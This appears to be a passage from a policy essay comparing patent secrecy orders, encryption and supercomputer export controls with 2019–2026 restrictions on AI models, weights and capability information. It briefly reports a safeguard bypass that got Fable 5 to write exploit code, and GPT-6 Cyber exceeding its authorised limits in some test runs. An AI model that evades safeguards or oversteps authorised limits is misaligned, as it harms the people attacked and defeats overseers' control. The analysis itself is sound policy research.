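Renewal has not stopped orders from accumulating. In 2021 the government renewed every order in force. From 2020 to 2024 it imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81, which means it rescinded about one in 370 of those in force each year. The total for 2025 is apparently 6,543. That figure comes from *Your patent sucks*, an informal talk for inventors, but it matches the 102 new orders and 30 rescissions given in *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (bikepaths.vercel.app).

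The fall in rescissions matters more than the rise in new orders. If both rates stay constant, Little's law puts the eventual total at

new orders per year ÷ share rescinded per year.

In 2006 the government imposed 108 secrecy orders and rescinded about one in 61 of those in force. At those rates, the total would level off near 6,600. From 2020 to 2024 it imposed an average of 135 new orders a year, only a quarter more, but it rescinded one in 370 a year, so the total would level off at about 50,000. That would take centuries, so the figure is not a forecast, but it shows how little the yearly renewal now limits the total.

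The number of secrecy orders has also fallen at times. After the Second World War the government rescinded 6,575 wartime orders, although nearly 2,400 were in force again by 1951. The total also fell from 5,540 in 1994 to 4,915 in 2005. The 1951 renewal rule applied during both that decline and the later rise, so the rule alone explains neither. The total might have grown faster without it.

Greater danger might explain the growth, but outsiders cannot check because the government has not published its criteria. The increase in 2024 came mainly from the Navy, which sponsored 168 new orders, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force, which sponsored 113, up from 43. Orders for classified inventions rose from 8 to 94. The military may have found more dangerous inventions, or it may have changed how it handles its own applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump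 from Barring Membership* (2025) puts patent applications at 600,000 a year, so the new orders in 2024 covered only about 0.06% of them.

A more likely reason for the low rate of release is that few people ask for it. Most orders cover inventions developed with government backing, and none of the 356 new orders in 2024 applied to a private inventor without government ties. A private inventor who wants an order lifted must first petition the commissioner of patents and then appeal within the same agency. Aftergood (2010) objected that the procedure was closed and had no external review, and *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a student note in a law review, proposes better ways for judges to examine the orders. Renewing an order is easy for an official who also decided to impose it and hears from nobody who wants it lifted.

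### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government put strong encryption on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, and the State Department controlled its export. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence first, or risk civil and criminal penalties. He sued, and a federal judge held that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

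In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses and carries far fewer restrictions. Encryption was still a controlled export, so a count of controlled items would not have shown most of this loosening.

In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Bernstein's case that the remaining limits on publication were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules again before it could do so. The case ended a few years later on procedural grounds, without a final appellate ruling, but by then the restrictions Bernstein had challenged were gone.

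SAN (2026), a news site, credits the first ruling with pushing the Clinton administration to act. The order of events fits that account, and the government also faced a possible defeat in court when it relaxed the rules a second time. But the 1996 transfer applied to commercial products in general, while Bernstein's complaint was about publishing his own code. If the government had been responding only to him, it could have made a much smaller change. Companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad also stood to gain from the transfer, and the dates alone don't show how much they, rather than the court, influenced the decision.

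### The speed limit on exported computers

The record on computers is more detailed. Fast computers can help a country simulate nuclear explosions and design weapons, so the United States required a licence to export any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes how the government repeatedly raised this threshold. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The later figures here are for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

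| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | What prompted the change |
|---|---:|---|
| 1992 | 195 | (starting point) |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Faster machines and new uses |
| 1996 | 7,000 | A study that called the machines too widely available to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Technical advances and foreign supply |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
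| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers built on a new Intel chip |

From 1996 to 2002 the threshold doubled about every fifteen months, but much of that increase only kept pace with the technology. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the government had left the threshold at 7,000, exporters would have needed a licence to send many ordinary office computers to China. The restriction would have covered far more computers without anyone deciding to extend it, and without the computers becoming any more dangerous.

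The last increase in the table shows how closely the limit followed the market. The new limit was 190,000 MTOPS, about the speed expected of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. According to IT World Canada, the Bush administration expected such machines to become widely available in early 2002 and concluded that buyers would get them from other countries if American firms could not sell them. In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* announced a further relaxation, to match a list agreed with other exporting countries.

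Foreign suppliers did not always push the limit up. The United States and Japan, the two major makers of supercomputers, had an agreement on export limits. In 1993 the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and would go no higher than 1,500. The two governments could hold a joint limit while their companies made nearly all the machines. That became much harder once buyers could link ordinary processors, each legal to export, into a cluster that approached the power of a supercomputer.

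The controls also tightened at times. A Russian nuclear weapons centre obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems machine. In 1997 Congress, worried about the spread of weapons, required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Under the U.S. Code, the export needed a licence if any one of five senior officials objected in writing. The government also had to check on the computers after delivery. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 checks, some on machines that were by then too slow to need controlling.

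Congress also made the controls harder to loosen. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security, and then waiting six months. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In January 2001 President Clinton said he wanted to end the computer controls but that the law prevented it. In 2003 the House voted down a repeal of the 1997 requirements, 217 to 207.

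The required reports did not show that the higher limits were safe, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the justifications for years. GAO's *Export Controls*, on the 1996 change, found that the study used to justify it gave no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. GAO later told the Senate that the administration had based the limits on what was on the market, without specifying which military uses it wanted to prevent. The rules never defined "widely available" or "controllable". After the 2002 increase, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that a new report still did not fully meet the law's requirements. The government loosened the controls without establishing what it was giving up, though it may well have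 been right that controls on common machines were futile. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that restrictions can shrink than that these ones shrank for good reasons.

### What made officials loosen a control

Compulsory review had surprisingly little effect. The patent law requires officials to renew each secrecy order every year to keep it in force, yet the orders accumulated. The computer law required the president to justify each loosening to Congress, yet the limit rose more than sixfold in the two years after August 2000. If the formal burden had decided the results, the secrecy orders should have lapsed and the computer limit should have stayed where it was.

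Unlike most patent orders, the computer controls affected a group that would profit from their removal. American firms dominated world sales of fast computers and told Congress that foreign competitors would take any sale they lost. Industry pressure is difficult to separate from foreign availability because the industry's main argument was that foreign machines were available. That argument is sound when it's true, but companies have an interest in exaggerating availability, which is why GAO's complaint about the missing evidence matters.

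The computer case also fits the erosion view described earlier, that the timing of releases follows the market more closely than any assessment of danger. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a product that companies were about to sell. Encryption is harder to fit to this view, because one person's lawsuit may have brought about a change that benefited a whole industry, even without a final judgment. But Bernstein was in an unusually good position to bring a challenge, since he had written what the government was restricting and knew exactly what it was.

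The patent and computer cases also differ in how much each decision covers. A single change to the computer threshold freed thousands of machines at once and forced someone to ask whether the rule still made sense. Patent officials renew secrecy orders one invention at a time, so they can keep renewing old orders without asking whether the whole category still deserves secrecy. They could also be blamed if they released an invention and it went wrong.

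### How far the older cases apply to AI

Dangerous findings about AI models are more like secret patents than like computers. The holder gains little by publishing them, the criteria are often private, and hardly anyone outside knows enough to ask for a particular finding. If the person who withheld a finding reviewed that decision each year, they would therefore probably renew it most of the time. The comparison fails when a company restricts its own finding, because the company can release it whenever it likes and its researchers may press it to, whereas a secrecy order binds an inventor who may want to publish. The Patent Office can also count its orders because each belongs to a numbered application, but a finding that a company has never disclosed has no equivalent record.

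The classification record applies most directly to findings that governments hold, and there it mainly shows that restricted findings are hard to count. Anyone counting restricted AI findings would have to decide, as ISOO did, whether ten reports of one dangerous result are one item or ten. Publishing separate counts of distinct findings and documents would avoid mixing the two.

AI also weakens the assumption that information becomes safer to release as it ages. Klein warns that language models may be able to guess redacted words by learning from other documents, including leaked ones, and that next year's models may guess words that today's can't. A partly redacted report could therefore reveal more over time, even if its text stays the same. Klein opposes drastically cutting what the government releases because he thinks the damage to public trust would be intolerable. For new documents,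 he suggests replacing black boxes with short bracketed descriptions, which hide the length of the missing text.

Model weights are subject to the same pressures that loosened the computer controls. Companies want to sell, and foreign rivals may offer something equivalent. But the government could reverse some of its mistakes with computers. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the 16 machines out of the weapons centre, and the machine in China came back to the United States. Nobody can recall weights in that way. Relaxing controls on them by mistake therefore does more harm, and claims that similar weights are available abroad should be supported by better evidence than the computer reports contained.

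Encryption is an even looser parallel for weights. A competent programmer can write a working encryption program from a published description, so controlling the code protects little once the method is known. A description of a frontier model, however, doesn't give the reader its weights. Some lawyers also argue that weights have less constitutional protection than source code and research papers, so a challenger could not count on repeating Bernstein's success.

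The danger also differs in kind. Much of the worry about exported computers concerned military advantage, which depends on what other countries have. A machine that gave China an advantage in 1996 gave it little in 2004, when faster ones were common. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains dangerous when a better model appears. The case for withholding it weakens only if defences improve or the same help is available elsewhere, so a limit that rises with the best model on the market would eventually allow its release.

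A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover too many ordinary models and also miss some dangerous ones. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold would cover more ordinary models, just as 7,000 MTOPS would have covered office computers. The computing power needed for any given ability also keeps falling, so developers could build dangerous models below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt more models of both kinds, and lowering it would do the reverse. Regulators who use such a threshold would have to test what the models near it can do, which is the kind of analysis GAO repeatedly asked for and did not get.

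## The record for AI models and weights, 2019 to 2026

Sellers and foreign rivals helped loosen the limit on exported computers, and AI models have both. The table near the end of this section lists ten restrictions on models or weights. Seven began in 2026, so most of the record is less than a year old.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. It feared people would use the largest one to produce fake news and spam. It released intermediate versions in May and August, watched for misuse, and published the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

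OpenAI lifted this restriction without an outside order, as we would expect if restrictions follow danger. But two recent Brown University graduates had already trained and published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so the restriction protected very little in its last two months or so.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence meant partly to prevent misuse. About a week later someone posted the weights online, so anyone could get them even though Meta hadn't lifted the restriction.

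### The export control on weights

The US government first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also created category 4E091 on the Commerce Control List for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. A company would have needed a licence to send weights above the threshold to most of the world. It could still have let foreigners use the model over the internet while the weights stayed on its own servers.

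The control did not apply to published weights. A company would therefore have needed permission to send a model to one customer in Brazil, but not to post it for anyone in the world to download. That looks perverse if the aim is to keep weights from adversaries, though a defender of the exemption could reply that a licence achieves nothing once everyone has a copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can therefore work only at the right chokepoints.

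The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without a new decision by officials. The old computer limit had no such feature, so officials had to keep raising it.

In May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It formally did so on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that the government never enforced the old rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the change removed 4E091. The control was in the published regulations for 22 months but restricted nobody in practice, so nobody learned how well it worked. A study that measures duration from published rules would wrongly count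 it as 22 months of restriction.

The document that removed the control on weights also tightened the controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. They also need one to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The government still wants to keep these companies from training advanced models, but it now relies on controlling the hardware.

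### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic imposed the first restriction of 2026 itself. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, whom the law firm HSF Kramer describes as a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, plus the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and provided Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

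Three days later the government barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

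Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the directive was prompted by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

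If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the order was clearly over-restrictive. But Anthropic was losing sales when it ran them, and the letter contained no analysis to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic also left a better argument for the order unanswered, which is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the more dangerous abilities. An official who learned that one technique could get past them had reason to wonder what the next would expose. A short suspension makes sense if someone uses the time to find out, as Anthropic and the government did. This argument doesn't explain why the order had to take effect within 90 minutes or why it covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

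The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By Anthropic's dates the controls lasted 18 days, which falls between the two weeks given in the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and the roughly three weeks reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

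The models came back under stricter conditions. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of serious bypasses. According to HSF Kramer, it also changed its privacy policy to say it may collect customers' nationality. Anthropic could then cut off only foreigners under a future order, which could make the order less disruptive but also easier to keep in place, since American customers would have less reason to complain.

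### GPT-5.6 and government approval of customers

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the government. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The order to Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department, and AI companies were unsure who was in charge. Executive Order 14409 was supposed to provide a voluntary framework for such cases, but the government had not yet set one up.

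OpenAI said it expected to make the model widely available "in the coming weeks", and released it publicly on 9 July, after 13 days. This was the first restriction in the record with even a rough end date, and OpenAI kept to it. One case is weak evidence that end dates work, especially because OpenAI had a strong commercial incentive to meet this one and had objected to the arrangement from the beginning. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

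The government seems to have kept a role in choosing customers after both restrictions ended. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

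Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the disagreement matters for an audit. A company that has just seen the government cut off a rival's product in 90 minutes may agree to a request it would otherwise refuse. An auditor who looked only for export-control orders would find that the restriction on Anthropic ended on 30 June, and could miss any continuing limit on Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners.

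### Trusted access after July

By September, OpenAI was applying trusted access to particular functions of a model. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber danger. OpenAI limited the released version to defensive security work and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

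On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It went to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier for organisations that do authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, all approved Daybreak Red customers were due to get it over the following weeks. The same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in that tier.

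GPT-6 Cyber may have had a narrower release than GPT-5.6 Cyber because it was more dangerous. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting specified vulnerabilities, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. However, without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its authorised limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for the older model. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and independent checks were limited. Based on these figures, OpenAI seems to have restricted GPT-6 Cyber mainly because of what a customer could do with it, and less because of what it might do by itself.

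Withholding such a model also hurts defenders. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious and previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. A small company or hospital outside the programme can't use the model to search its own systems. OpenAI is backing a separate $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with few resources, but this doesn't change the vetting.

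The November releases suggest a way to check whether restrictions under trusted access are growing. If developers open each older model to more customers as a newer one arrives, only models near the frontier stay restricted. An auditor could record how many generations the best cyber model available to all vetted customers is behind the frontier, and do the same for the best one available to the public. A growing gap would be a warning sign, though a jump in danger between generations could also explain it.

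### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on its index of general capabilities. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the lag may have shrunk by less than this difference.

More recent scores show a substantial gap, measured in points instead of months. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combination of tests, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index. Xiaomi reported 46.3 on the same index for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open-weight model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says that Chinese companies made significant progress in closing the gap during the summer. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American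 Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Chinese models have become the worldwide default for developers who want to download a model.

The lag gives a rough idea of how long a restriction can be useful. If it is a year, restricting an ability that first appeared in April 2026 could keep it from the public until about April 2027, but if it is three months, the protection would have run out in July 2026. We can't tell from general scores which figure is closer, because an open-weight model may be three months behind at mathematics and a year behind at writing exploits. Anthropic's tests after the June order were closer to what an auditor needs, since they compared models on the tasks that had caused the alarm.

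The spread of open-weight models also counts against the idea that restrictions have tightened steadily since 2019. That year, OpenAI thought GPT-2 might be too dangerous to publish. Anyone can now download models that write far better, and developers reserve their strictest limits for abilities such as finding vulnerabilities that experts have missed. A model must now be far more capable before its developer withholds it. OpenAI may have been too cautious in 2019, which would explain part of this change and make that year a poor baseline.

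### Closure for commercial reasons

Most closed weights tell us nothing about danger, because a company would probably keep them for commercial reasons even if the model were harmless.

Meta's releases show why a count of closed models would mislead. After publishing the weights of its Llama models for several years, the company withheld those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for fewer American barriers to open models. In September he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay counts as a restriction motivated by danger if his explanation is accurate, but the withholding of Muse Spark's weights counts only if Meta can show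 that danger was the reason.

A restriction is more likely to have a motive other than profit if the company turns away paying customers. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and keeps its weights, as any business might. It gives up revenue by refusing to sell Mythos 5 to most of the same customers, so danger or government pressure is a more likely explanation. This test is imperfect because a company can also gain publicity by calling a product too dangerous to sell. It also fails when a company withholds weights but sells access to the same model, because both safety and profit are reasons to do that.

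Companies also keep the weights of older models private. The Manhattan Institute attributes this partly to fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a more capable one. This concern is commercial, but it is also about security when the copy would lack the original's safeguards.

### Rules for releasing weights in tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that could lead it to withhold some of them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a set of conditions for future releases. DeepSeek assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Inc. Russia sets out the three levels:

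| Level | How the model compares in a given area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Behind the best open-weight models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Level with or ahead of the best open-weight models, but behind the best closed ones | Further assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, perhaps in stages |
| L3 | Level with or ahead of the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

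If DeepSeek can't show that margin for an L3 model, it may delay release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. It decides separately whether to offer the model on its own servers. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company will test models it is considering releasing for download with its online service's safeguards switched off. This is sensible because people who download the weights don't get those safeguards.

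Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of cyber skill and the best closed model scores 70 (the figures are invented). A DeepSeek model that scores 60 is at L2. If another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed. The restriction loosens automatically when withholding the model protects less, much as 4E091 would have. Its weakness is that one careless release by any company also lowers the standard for DeepSeek.

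DeepSeek hasn't yet withheld the weights of any particular model under the policy. If it does, customers who want that model will depend more on DeepSeek's paid service, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether the motive was safety or profit. They could use the policy's levels to judge this later. If open-weight rivals overtake a withheld L3 model, it should drop to L1 and go through the standard checks. If the model passes and DeepSeek still withholds the weights, safety is no longer a good explanation for the decision.

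On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some large models. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The Straits Times describes the last two as applying only to models trained on "important data", so the draft may cover fewer models than the thresholds alone suggest. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source technology could receive automatic licences. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), access through application programming interfaces (which let other software use a model on its developer's servers)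 would also be exempt. The proposal was not yet in force when consultation opened, and consultation ran until 15 November.

A fixed limit of two trillion parameters would cover more models each year, as the old limit on exported computers did. Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. A top-ten rule would always cover about ten models per ranking, however dangerous they were.

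The Manhattan Institute proposes a rule to encourage AI companies to release model weights. American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, they would get it if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass an independent risk evaluation. The schedule could put pressure on evaluators to approve models on time, and the institute accepts that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

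### Counting the changes

The table lists the main publicly known restrictions from 2019 to early December 2026. It leaves out proposals and models kept closed for ordinary commercial reasons. Minimum durations run to 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber.

| Began | Imposed by | Scope | End date stated | Lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI | Largest GPT-2 weights | No | 264 days | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
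| Feb 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights, except for approved researchers | No | About a week | A leak |
| Jan 2025 | Commerce Department | Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | No | 22 months on paper, unenforced | A new administration withdrew it |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, except for Glasswing partners | No | No general release reported | Fable 5, a safeguarded later model, went on sale in June |
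| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5, except for Glasswing partners | No | At least 149 days | No end reported |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals | No | 18 days, with partial relief after 14 | A new classifier and security commitments |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, at White House request | GPT-5.6, except for approved partners | "Coming weeks" | 13 days | Public release on 9 July |
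| July 2026 (reported) | White House | Choice of Glasswing and Daybreak partners | No | Unknown | No end reported |
| 3 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Astra's advanced cyber functions | No, but in stages | At least 63 days | Partly opened through Daybreak |
| 5 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber, except for selected customers | "Coming weeks" for the rest of Daybreak Red | Unknown | No end reported |

Each of the ten rows is a tightening. There are five clear loosenings: the full release of GPT-2, the withdrawal of 4E091, the partial and then full reversal of the June order, and the public release of GPT-5.6. The LLaMA leak doesn't count as a loosening because nobody decided to loosen a restriction.

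A different but equally reasonable way of counting gives eight tightenings and eight loosenings. It leaves Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Cyber out of the tightenings because they were new models under existing trusted access programmes. It also adds GPT-2's two intermediate releases and the wider access to GPT-5.6 Cyber to the loosenings.

Tightenings would probably lead even without drift, because in so young a record several restrictions have had little time to end.

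The two restrictions of 2026 that clearly ended lasted 13 and 18 days. Their average understates how long restrictions last, because it leaves out the limits on Mythos 5 and on Astra's cyber functions, which had already lasted much longer. The two may have been brief because of commercial pressure, since they kept mass-market products from paying customers, or because the danger was lower, since those products had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Both explanations fit, and the record has too few cases to separate them.

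The record rules out the simplest kind of ratchet, in which no restriction is ever lifted. But other conditions can remain after a restriction formally ends, as the stricter classifier did after the June order ended. The record can't show how often governments restrict models in private. Outsiders learned about the June order because Anthropic published a statement the day it received the order, while hundreds of millions of people were losing access to a product. A smaller developer with an unreleased model might receive a similar order and tell nobody.

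A better test of drift will come when an open-weight model matches Mythos 5 on the same cyber tasks. Withholding Mythos 5 would then do much less to stop attackers, though Anthropic could still argue that Mythos 5 was easier to use or more reliable. If Anthropic kept the same limits for years without evidence of either, the restriction would have remained after the reason for it was gone.

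## The record for information about AI capabilities

A new restriction on information about AI capabilities can easily go unnoticed, because nobody loses access to a model when a company or agency stops publishing its test results. By contrast, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers noticed at once. Most of the evidence comes from restrictions that someone chose to announce and from an index that scores AI companies on what they disclose.

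### The secret test in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require agencies to publish the threshold, the scores or the names of the models that cross the threshold.

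A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, who may then have it for some time before the public does. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

All of this is formally voluntary, and nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president may have given up very little by including this disclaimer. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, points out that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order names none.

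Critics on both left and right think the system is compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary approval regime, and cites the suspension of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. But the government suspended Fable 5 under existing export-control powers, and the disclaimer covers only section 3. The suspension therefore doesn't show that the order itself compels anyone, though it does show why a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary test, since the government could still use its other powers.

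The order sets deadlines only for starting work. It sets none for reviewing the benchmark or ending its secrecy, and the instruction to "maintain" the benchmark suggests that officials expect it to last. The ordinary classification rules still apply, including automatic declassification of most records at 25 years, but by 2051 a threshold from 2026 will be mainly of historical interest. A president could end the arrangement much sooner. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. That kind of ending would depend on who won an election, whether or not the test still needed to be secret.

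It is harder to say how much openness the order replaced. Under earlier agreements, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either. Even so, the American and British AI safety institutes published joint reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the American institute published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. The testers could publish those results if their superiors agreed, whereas someone must formally declassify the result of a classified test before it can be published.

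The Congressional Research Service also warned that the voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow. Secrecy makes those gaps hard to see. If the government never examines a powerful model, a reader of the order can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold or its developer never submitted it.

### A framework that is neither classified nor public

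The same agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington the next day to review it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. She described the text under review as a draft and could not establish whether it was final.

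According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the test and its threshold are classified, but the framework is not. Because the White House withheld the framework without classifying it, nobody had to be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Even a perfect count of classification decisions would not include the decision to withhold it.

Officials had given no public reason for the refusal when Forlini wrote. She suggested they might be protecting national security or might not want comments from outside experts. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

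Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same week. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) reports their complaint that the government's standards for judging a model's risk were opaque. In the letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), the senators asked what standards the administration used to restrict a model's release, export or customers, and what legal authority it relied on. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". Officials could publish the framework the same way, with any sensitive passages in an annex.

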